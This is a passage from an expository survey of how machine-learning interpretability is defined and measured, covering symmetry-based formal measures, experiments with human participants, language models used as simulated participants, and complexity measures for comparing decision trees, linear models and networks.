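*The Standard Interpretable Model* reorganises the theory into a procedure for measuring and building models. Barbiero and colleagues begin with premises about a reader, express the premises as symmetries, and convert each symmetry into a quantity that is zero when the model satisfies it. They work through the procedure for a reader with a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies, and limited time or computing power. They assume that such a reader needs three things:

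- The model and the reader agree on what each concept means.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts.
- The model combines the concepts in ways that the reader can work through.

A researcher measures agreement about a concept by comparing how the reader and the model rank examples. Suppose a reader ranks four apples from smallest to largest, and the model gives them size scores of 1, 3, 2 and 4. The model reverses one of the six pairs, a violation rate of 17 percent. Only the order matters, because the numbers people attach to words such as "large" are arbitrary. In a small artificial test of three models, a network that learned to copy human scores had the lowest average error but the most reversed pairs.

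The measure of dependence on concepts uses gradients, which show how fast the output changes as each input changes. Suppose the output is 3*a* + 4*b*, and the reader has a concept for *a* but none for *b*. The gradient is (3, 4), and the share of its squared length that lies outside the reader's concepts is 16 ÷ (9 + 16) = 0.64. A share of 0 would mean that the concepts account for every change in the output. But shares above 0 depend on the units. If *b* is measured in units ten times as large, the same model becomes 3*a* + 40*b*, and the share rises to 0.99. The measure can therefore show whether a model breaks the premise, but the size of the violation is hard to interpret unless the inputs share a natural scale.

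For a reader who reasons linearly, the measure of tractability tests how far the model departs from a straight line. On a straight line, the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side. For the curve *c*², the value at 3 is 9, but the average of the values at 2 and 4 is (4 + 16) ÷ 2 = 10. Other readers need other tests; for example, one who divides the inputs into regions, as a decision tree does, would require the output to stay constant within each region.

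These measures can supply what the training recipe adapted by Laub and colleagues leaves unspecified, because each can be a penalty with its own weight. Barbiero and colleagues found that penalties produced only approximate results, and only near the training data. They prefer to build the premises into the model's structure, for instance by computing the final prediction from concept scores alone.

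Barbiero and colleagues also applied the measures to existing models. When they asked two models that handle both images and text which of two pictures was redder, the answer could depend on which picture came first. They also had the language model Qwen2.5 write out its reasoning. The violation for dependence on that reasoning was above 0.8, which suggests that the text had little connection with what determined the answer. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, about 500 of those concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1, although they concede that a person would struggle to inspect even 500.

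### Does interpretability still cost accuracy?

*The Standard Interpretable Model* claims that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". To test this, Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary language model and four interpretable ones on short, simple stories. The models had 4 million to 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The interpretable models also had 623 concepts. The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

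The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary one. The other three interpretable models added a "residual", a component that can use information the concepts leave out, and this closed most of the gap. The team's preferred design, in which the residual cannot influence how the concept component learns, had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. People could also steer its text by switching on a group of concepts, which more than doubled the probability of related words.

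However, when the researchers switched off the residual, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the model that used only concepts. With the residual on, two passages with identical concept scores can lead to different predictions, which violates the premise that output depends only on concepts. The full set of guarantees therefore applies only to the concept component, which predicts badly without the residual. A reader who can extract that component and steer with it has gained something useful, but the experiment doesn't show that a model can be made interpretable without predicting less well. The abstract's claim that the interpretable models "match the performance" of opaque ones is also too strong, because they closed only most of the gap. The preferred model also had 6.0 million parameters, compared with the ordinary model's 4.2 million.

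### The reply to Murphy

Barbiero and colleagues offer their four symmetries as a rebuttal of Murphy's claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. They think the claim describes the current state of the field, not a limit on what is possible. Three of the symmetries refer explicitly to a human, and they argue that these can therefore handle differences between users and tasks "without abandoning mathematical universality".

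This is a good reply if "universal" means that one formula covers every class of model and every reader. It refutes the view that interpretability can't be defined mathematically because it depends on the reader. But in the stricter sense, a universal definition rates a model without reference to a reader, and the symmetries don't provide such a definition. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues had described their own definition as "not universal".

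The comparison with a drug dose is also limited, because a nurse can weigh a patient but nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring a reader's reasoning. The symmetries depend on the properties of the reader's mental models, which, according to the paper, "are assumed to be given". Researchers can collect some of this information fairly easily, for instance by asking people to rank apples by size. Establishing which functions a loan officer can reason about is much harder, since the answer may change with training and the time available.

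The choice of premises matters as much as the facts about the reader. Barbiero and colleagues call their framework a template, and compare changing its premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. Gambhir and colleagues instead hold that interpretability doesn't depend on domain knowledge and resembles the length of the shortest description of a model. On that premise, the small decision tree that splits on single pixels should count as highly interpretable because its description is very short, whereas Barbiero and colleagues don't count it as interpretable. Each verdict follows from its premises, and the template can't be used to determine which premises are right.

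Other recent work also takes the reader into account, along with other factors such as the question being asked. *GFGE* (2026) defines a model's interpretability in words, as the degree to which an observer can understand the mechanisms "relevant to a question". *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) treats interpretation as a measurement relative to an observer, and requires researchers to specify what the observer can access, what they ask, what they value and the medium of the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, reports that the field still has no consensus on what an explanation is. It asks researchers to state what they are explaining and to whom, which is a more modest request than a universal formula.

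In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues say that once somebody has fixed the premises, a computer can calculate how far a model satisfies them without a user study. They leave the question of which premises suit which people to user studies.

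## The case for testing with people, and its problems

Barbiero and colleagues give user studies a limited role, but other researchers would make them the main way to measure interpretability. These researchers hold that understanding happens in people, so a formula can only provide a computable proxy for it, which someone has to check against people before anyone relies on it.

Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, prefer the word "intelligibility", which they call "fundamentally human-centered", and say that no single solution fits everybody. Anyone who claims that a system is intelligible should say who needs to understand it and what their goals are, then state the claim as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. To meet that standard, "the bank's rule list is interpretable" could become "a new clerk with the list can predict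 19 decisions out of 20 in five minutes".

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, which works only if the receiver gets and understands it. They add that no drug company would sell a new drug based only on biological theory and trials in mice. The drug comparison still allows for formulas. Doctors routinely rely on proxies such as blood pressure, but only because earlier studies tied them to patients' health.

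### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the bank's rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers decide applications with and without the list |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the list's decisions for invented applicants |
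| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal proxy | A computer counts the list's conditions |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence, because they measure success at whatever the model is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim want them to include a demanding baseline. The baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task. Human-grounded tests are less realistic, but they are cheaper and draw on a larger pool of participants. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people follow best when they have very little time.

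Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formulas as proxies for interpretability, but consider them most appropriate once researchers have validated the class of models, or the quantity the computer will optimise, for example in human-grounded experiments. They also allow proxies when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

This condition limits where a proxy can be used. Suppose experiments show that clerks predict a rule list's decisions faster when the list has fewer conditions. A researcher can then count conditions to compare new rule lists for similar clerks. But the experiments don't justify counting the weights in a linear score, or counting conditions that concern single pixels.

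### What the tests ask people to do

The bank's rejected applicant has one missed payment, a debt figure of 45 and one year in her job. Researchers could use her case in several kinds of test:

- In forward simulation, a person sees the model or an explanation, along with the applicant's details, and predicts the model's decision. "Reject" is the correct answer whether or not she would have repaid the loan.
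- In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the decision and works out what would change it. A debt figure of 40 would be enough, and so would another year in her job.
- In an error-detection test, the person has to notice when the model is wrong. The bank's list ignores savings, so it would also reject someone with the same figures and enough money to clear her debts tomorrow.
- In a decision task, the person judges whether the applicant will repay, with the model's advice on the screen. Researchers compare the results with those of people who had no advice, or advice without an explanation.

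Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better. In any of these tests, they can record people's answers, how long they took and how confident they felt, and these measures don't always agree.

The result of a simulation test also depends on how its cases are chosen. Cases drawn from the bank's actual applicants would hardly ever reveal the misunderstanding of the clerk who looks only at the debt figure, but cases drawn evenly from all possible applicants would.

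### Interpretability as a hidden property

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or measure directly. A researcher can vary things that may influence it, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and measure behaviour that it may influence, such as how well people predict the model's output. Psychologists similarly infer intelligence from performance on tests.

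The team ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model's predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, but the model used either all eight or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people could also see the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment except one, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

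The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four versions and about 250 with no model. After ten practice apartments, each person with a model worked through twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. People who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them.

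The model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments, so they would have done better to follow it. People with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model. Those with the clear model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their estimates.

**Error detection.** The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. People who could see the model's weights had the information needed to spot the problem, yet they corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, but people who saw the weights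 made worse estimates of the true price.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave very similar results. The third had 1,000 participants, who estimated every price before they knew anything about the model and could then revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a standard measure of reliance:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ initial gap between that estimate and the model's prediction

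Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the opaque eight-input one. This time, however, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse when they got no warning, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who were warned.

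The clear two-input model came first on prediction but showed no advantage on reliance, and visible weights made errors harder to catch. If all three kinds of behaviour reflected one hidden property, a version that did well on one measure should tend to do well on the others. Perhaps interpretability is several quantities, as Lipton argued. Or perhaps people understood the clear model well but didn't look closely at the apartment, so the error test measured attention as well as understanding. The fourth experiment favours the second explanation, because the warning removed the difference without giving people any information about the model. But the evidence comes from lay people using one kind of model for one task, and the researchers expect that other settings might give other results.

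### Putting people inside the search for a model

Most experiments test a model that already exists. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, instead used people's responses to choose the model. The training recipe that Laub and colleagues adapted has a blank where the interpretability penalty should go, and here people fill it in. The aim is to find the model *M* with the largest value of

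*p*(data | *M*) × *p*(*M*)

The first term is high when *M* predicts accurately. The second is high when people find *M* easy to use, and it comes from timing them as they predict the model's output for particular cases:

score for a case = time limit − average time people take

A case scores 0 if people take longer than the limit on average. With a limit of 60 seconds, a case that takes people 20 seconds scores 40. The value of *p*(*M*) is proportional to the average score over a sample of cases.

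Each score requires a user study, so the method is designed to need few of them. It first trains 500 decision trees and considers only those that are accurate enough. People take an eight-question quiz about one tree. A statistical model then uses how long they take to estimate the times for the remaining trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar inputs take similar amounts of time. The next quiz is about a tree whose estimated time is short or still very uncertain.

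Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds of this with machine-learning researchers as participants. Nine people worked on trees that separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, and seven on trees that use census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Response times fell over the rounds. Practice probably explains little of the fall, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

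The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and on one that used few inputs for the census data. The search did not use these counts, so the results suggest that the best proxy depends on the data. However, with so few participants, the differences were not statistically significant. Timing people also rewards quick answers even if they are wrong, although accuracy stayed above 85 percent here.

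A simulation without people supports the same point. Lage and colleagues treated one proxy, such as the number of nodes, as true interpretability and ranked the models by another. The best model by the first proxy could rank far down by the second. Estimating the first proxy from a small sample of cases could give a better ranking than calculating the second exactly. This is a good argument for preferring a small, noisy experiment with people to a precise count, provided the experiment measures the right thing.

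### Different tasks, different rankings

Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) write in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that "different tasks require explanations with different properties". An experiment can therefore show that one model is more interpretable than another only for the task it tested. A critic could object that testing with people, like using the formulas, does not produce a universal ranking.

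Supporters of testing mostly accept this, and ask researchers to name the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to go further by finding regularities across tasks. They imagine a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measure in each cell of how well the method helped people with that task. Researchers could then use standard statistical techniques to look for a few underlying factors that explain the pattern. For instance, preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media both require a quick decision about a single case, so the same kinds of explanation might work for both. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the table would be expensive, since ten tasks and ten methods would take 100 experiments in real applications.

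### Whether simplified tasks predict real use

Forward simulation is popular because it's easy to run, but few jobs require people to predict a model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared it with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and an AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made a quarter of them wrong. Each explanation showed either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

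In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were given the AI's advice with explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Share who trusted it more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
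| Correct answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Preference and trust reversed between the two tasks. The prediction task also didn't show that people catch more of the AI's errors when they see similar plates. A designer who had run only that task would have found no difference in performance. They might have chosen the similar plates because people liked them, and so by luck made the better choice for catching errors.

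Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People who predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, whereas people who make their own decision can ignore it. In a follow-up, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

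Even a test with professionals can leave out important features of their work. In an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, three fraud analysts judged online purchases, and explanations appeared to make them more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Fraud made up 15 percent of the cases, the real rate, instead of half. Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the money lost through wrong decisions instead of the share of correct decisions. An analyst who approves nine honest purchases of $20 and one fraudulent purchase of $2,000 is 90 percent accurate, but has cost the company far more than she earned it. With these changes, the researchers found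 no evidence that the explanations helped.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses simulation to predict how useful an explanation will be, but they matter less if the aim is to measure understanding. An analyst might understand an explanation perfectly and still learn nothing new about fraud from it. Simulation tests come closer to measuring understanding, and decision tasks come closer to measuring usefulness. A researcher who defines interpretability as how well people understand a model has a reason to keep both.

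### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Asking people whether they find a model clear is easier than testing them, but their answers are a poor guide to how well they perform with it. In the decision task about food, people preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, although they caught more errors with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which misleading explanations made people trust a biased model almost ten times as much as truthful ones did.

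Interpretability tools can mislead experts too. Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using two popular tools. The data scientists were enthusiastic, but they often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, the tools would have seemed successful.

It is still useful to measure which models people prefer, as long as preference is measured separately and not treated as a measure of understanding. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to adopt a simple model because it appeals to them. In their experiments, every version of the model improved people's price estimates for ordinary apartments, so a version that more people agreed to use could do more good overall.

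### Who takes part, and what it costs

Lage and colleagues first tried their method on Mechanical Turk, where 33 people used one tree and 24 used another. The second tree looked slightly quicker by average time (30.9 seconds against 31.6), but the first looked quicker by median time (26.9 seconds against 30.3). Even with groups of this size, a single full run would have cost about $1,000, and reducing the noise would have required more participants. The small group of machine-learning researchers gave steadier results because the same people took every quiz, but they are unusually good at reading decision trees.

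The same difficulty affects recent work on language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested 28 student volunteers, 22 of whom used language models regularly or very often. People who have never used one might respond differently to the explanations. Suh and colleagues also found many studies that recruited college students to test systems meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and others that relied on two or three specialists.

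Suh and colleagues reply that the standard data sets for measuring accuracy are also biased and often unrepresentative, and researchers use them anyway. This is a fair argument against abandoning human tests altogether. But results from students still may not apply to pilots, so experiment reports need to describe the participants as carefully as the models.

Tests with lay people cost less than tests with specialists. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants about $7,300 in total for four experiments, based on the flat rates they used. Doctors and fraud analysts are harder to recruit, and their time costs more. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach add that a good study requires expertise in both machine learning and human-computer interaction, and has to separate the effects of the model, the explanation and the screen that displays them. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic experiments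 may slow the field down. They want researchers to find out why simple and realistic tasks give different results, so that cheap tests can be designed to predict real use.

### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues searched for papers on explainable AI with a librarian's help and found 18,254. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, included an evaluation by people.

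The true share is probably much higher. The search matched words such as "human" and "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" and "feedback", but not "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 percent. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five had tested its method with users. Some of the others may not need such a test, for instance if they use explanations to discover a scientific principle that experts can check directly. On either estimate, most papers support their claims in some other way.

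Many of the 128 evaluations were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In some evaluations, participants only said whether they thought a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical mistakes.

### Language models in place of participants

Researchers have begun to ask whether language models could replace the human participants in these tests. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models to repeat an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation. One part involved judging whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, and another whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The models' answers reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

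In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human studies. They expected a model to rank the explanations in the same order as people's scores did, but not to match the scores themselves. A model can score too high and still get the order right, as long as its errors are similar for each explanation. In one of the human studies, people learned to judge blood alcohol levels and got 63.6 percent right with one kind of explanation and 61.4 percent with another. If a model scored 10 points too high with the first and 11 too high with the second, the order would stay the same, at 73.6 to 72.4. If it scored 13 points too high with the second instead, the order would reverse, at 73.6 to 74.4.

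Kenny and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Agreement averaged 0.65. It ranged across tasks from 0.51 for people's willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection to 0.76 for their interest in a recommended film, and across models from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

These figures are less impressive than they look because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, half of which correlate positively with the human order, so a model guessing at random would appear to agree half the time. Two recent Claude models scored −0.5 on the task of improving a model's training data. The researchers also left one text-classification task out of the main results because the language models did so well without help that explanations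 could make little difference.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined that last problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict how another model would classify a text, for example by the occupation of the person it described. The other model was right on half of the test cases, so always giving the true answer would score 50 percent. On several data sets, language models scored above 70 percent when they were given only the category names, with no examples or explanations. To do that, they had to match at least 40 percent of the other model's mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

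Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. One method described the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor". Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on a set of texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons. The language models seem to have relied mainly on their own knowledge of the task.

Researchers can block this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0", but Poché and colleagues found that this allows another shortcut. They wrote a sham explanation that revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It contained no information about how the model under study worked, yet it scored higher than every real method they tested. They recommend including a sham like this in every such test, using several language models, and choosing more cases where the model under study is wrong.

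People fall back on their own knowledge too. In the apartment experiments, people who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd number of bathrooms, and so guessed its predictions too low. But language models and people may make different assumptions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that when a small change in wording greatly altered a question's meaning, the models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

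In Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, a test that uses a language model as the participant is a formal proxy, because no person takes part, so by their condition researchers must first validate it against people. Schröder and colleagues want this done for every new application, which, if taken strictly, would require the experiment that researchers hoped to avoid. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the kind of test that Poché and colleagues criticise, proposes the more modest use of language models as a rough, large-scale approximation that helps to justify later studies with people. Kenny and colleagues similarly suggest using them to shortlist explanations, which researchers can then test with people.

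## Whether one scale can rank different kinds of model

An experiment can compare a decision tree with a linear score directly, because both groups of participants do the same task. A formula has to count a model's parts, such as conditions, weights or network connections. These are different units, so a single scale needs a rule for converting between them.

### Two policies for a committee of five

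Suppose a committee of five votes on each loan, and the bank lends if at least three members vote yes. A linear model of this policy adds 1 point for each yes vote and approves the loan at 3 points, so it has five weights and a threshold. A decision tree must test the votes one at a time, and can stop as soon as three of them agree. It can stop in 2 ways after three votes, 6 ways after four and 12 ways after five. The tree therefore has 20 leaves and 19 tests, and testing the votes in a different order would not make it smaller. With 21 members, the linear model would need 21 weights and the tree would need 705,432 leaves.

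A decision takes at most 21 tests in the larger tree and five in the smaller one, so even the larger tree is quick to use. Its size matters only to someone who wants to understand the whole policy.

Now suppose the bank lends if the number of yes votes is odd. Computer scientists call this policy parity and often use it as a test case. Changing any one vote reverses the decision, so a tree has to test all five votes every time, which takes 31 tests and 32 leaves. No linear model can represent parity. If three members vote no, the bank lends when exactly one of the other two votes yes, and the example of the student who thinks only in weighted sums showed that weighted sums can't reproduce that pattern.

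A third form, the decision diagram, is a tree whose branches can rejoin. For majority, the diagram only has to track how many members have voted each way so far. For parity, it tracks whether the number of yes votes so far is odd or even.

| Policy | Linear model | Tree | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 5 weights and a threshold | 19 tests, 20 leaves | 9 tests, 2 endings |
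| Parity of five | Impossible | 31 tests, 32 leaves | 9 tests, 2 endings |

For majority, one weight replaces about four tests. Parity gives no such ratio, because no number of weights can replace its 31 tests. A person who can count doesn't need any of these forms. They can use the short rule "Lend if the number of yes votes is odd", though someone who had only the tree might take a long time to notice it.

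### Decision complexity

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, wanted to know how much accuracy people lose by choosing a small tree over a more complex model, so they needed a measure that covers both. They define a model's "decision complexity" as the minimum number of parameters it needs to make a prediction for a new case, and explain what to count in each class:

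- For a decision tree, count the nodes, including the leaves.
- For a random forest, add up the nodes of all its trees.
- For a linear model, count the inputs, plus one if there is a constant.
- For a neural network, count the connections between nodes.
- For *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, count all the past cases.

The bank's tree has three tests and four leaves, so it scores 7. The linear score has three weights and a constant, so it scores 4. The network has five connections (*m* to *a*, *d* to *b*, *t* to *b*, *a* to the output, and *b* to the output), so it scores 5. It therefore counts as simpler than the tree, although the two make identical decisions and most people would rather read the tree.

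Jo and colleagues calculated the measure for models that predict reoffending, income and credit risk. They also judged for themselves how easily a person could simulate each kind of model.

| Model | Reoffending | Income | Credit risk | Judged ease of simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with three levels of tests | 15 | 15 | 15 | High |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-high |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
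| *k*-nearest neighbours | 4,629 | 22,621 | 750 | Medium-low |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

The measure agrees with their judgement at the extremes, but not in the middle. On the first two data sets, the neural network scores as simpler than an ordinary decision tree, although they judged the tree easier to simulate. The network's score also depends only on its layout. Each network has 100 hidden nodes, so it has 100 connections per input and another 100 to the output, however complicated the function it has learned.

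The rule for trees also does not match the definition, which concerns what a model needs for one prediction. The rule counts every node, but a single case never visits most of them. This gives the majority tree a score of 39, against 6 for the linear model. Counting only the nodes that one case can visit gives the tree at most 6, for five tests and a leaf, and the two models tie. Jo and colleagues describe their measure as an extension of sparsity (the size of a model) that also captures part of simulatability, but in this example the two ideas give very different results.

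### Counting the work of one prediction

Friedler and colleagues count the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on a given input, as a proxy for the work a person would have to do by hand. In their example tree, an input that stops at a depth of 5 takes 17 operations, and one that stops at a depth of 10 takes 32. Each test takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the current node is a leaf, and choosing a branch.

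Counting operations works for any model a computer can run, so it is more general than a list of rules for each class of model. But a step that is easy for a person can count the same as a harder one. Checking whether a node is a leaf takes a glance, while multiplying −218 by 0.2 takes some effort, and each can count as one operation.

To test whether the count predicts what people can do, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all fitted to artificial data. Participants first calculated the model's output for one input. They then said what the output would be after a small change to that input, without blanks to fill in for redoing the calculation. Guessing would have been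 right 50 percent of the time on either task.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did best with trees on both tasks. On the original input, the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant. On the changed input, participants did not do significantly better than chance with the network after correction for multiple tests.

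These results support the usual ranking of the three classes more than they support the operation count. People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only among the trees. Every logistic regression needed fewer operations than any of the networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of the class. Friedler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but only the networks were that large. Testing the count as a common scale would require trees, linear models and networks with the same number of operations.

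### Measuring the function instead of its form

Another approach avoids the problem of units by ignoring how the model is written. In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) split any model's predictions into a constant, a separate curve for each input, and a remainder due to interactions between inputs. They then take three measurements.

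To test whether a model uses a feature, a computer replaces that feature's value with values from other cases and checks whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses the feature.

**Interaction strength.** This is the share of the variation in predictions that the separate curves miss:

interaction strength = squared error of the summed curves ÷ squared variation of the predictions around their average

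To measure curve complexity, the computer approximates each curve with straight segments and counts the numbers needed to describe them. A straight line scores 1. The overall score is an average over the inputs, giving more weight to those with larger effects.

If all 32 patterns of votes are equally common, the majority policy has an interaction strength of about 0.30. One vote raises the chance of approval by 37.5 percentage points on average, and the sum of these average effects accounts for about 70 percent of the variation in decisions. Parity has an interaction strength of 1, and one vote has no effect on average because it turns approvals into rejections as often as the reverse. This ranking suits someone who wants to plot the effect of each input, since the plots for parity would all be flat lines.

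Like any measure based only on a model's decisions, these three measures can't distinguish the bank's rule list from its network. Their values also depend on which output the researcher measures. The linear model of the majority policy has an interaction strength of 0.30 if the output is the decision, and 0 if the output is the number of points.

Curve complexity can also be higher for a model that is easier to read. In an experiment with real data on predicting the age of abalone, a tree with at most two levels of tests had a curve complexity of 3.0, while a random forest had 1.7. The forest scored lower because its predictions change more smoothly, so straight lines fit them better, but the tree is easier to read. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore a model's structure and can be large for short trees. They aim to predict how reliable and compact separate explanations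 of a model will be, and structure matters less for that purpose.

They don't combine the measurements into one number either. In an example predicting wine quality, a computer search of several model classes returned 27 models with different trade-offs, from which the user chooses. One used all 11 inputs and had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. Another used only four inputs and had an average error of 0.59 and an interaction strength of 0.2. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) keeps this approach but replaces curve complexity with the share of inputs whose effect changes direction. This measure suits people who mainly want to know whether increasing an input raises or lowers the prediction.

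Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, do offer a single number. They write that there is still "no canonical, model-agnostic way to gauge a model's complexity", and they distinguish the complexity of a model from that of the function it has learned. A flexible model can learn a simple function, for instance if training sets all its weights to zero. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, concerns the model's flexibility. It compares the internal features that a model computes for different cases:

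complexity = 1 − average squared similarity between the features of two cases

A model that treats all cases alike scores 0. For a decision tree, two cases have a similarity of 1 if they reach the same leaf and 0 otherwise, so the complexity is the share of pairs that reach different leaves. With 100 past applicants spread evenly over the leaves, a tree with four leaves scores 0.76, one with ten leaves scores 0.91, and one with 100 leaves scores 1. Allerbo and Schön prove that the measure rises with every split. But going from ten leaves to 100 adds less to the score than going from four to ten, even though it gives a reader 100 rules to follow instead of ten. The measure seems better suited to Allerbo and Schön's other purposes, such as studying how well flexible models predict new cases.

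### Ranking classes by how easily a computer can explain them

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer a precise question about a model's output, called an explainability query, rather than by counting the model's parts. One class is more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is easier to answer for the first class. This avoids having to decide how many weights are equivalent to one condition, because computational difficulty is measured the same way for every class.

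They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The bank's tree fits if its inputs are whether the applicant has missed three payments or more, whether her debt figure is above 40, and whether she has held her job for two years. The rejected applicant's answers are no, yes and no. The three main queries are:

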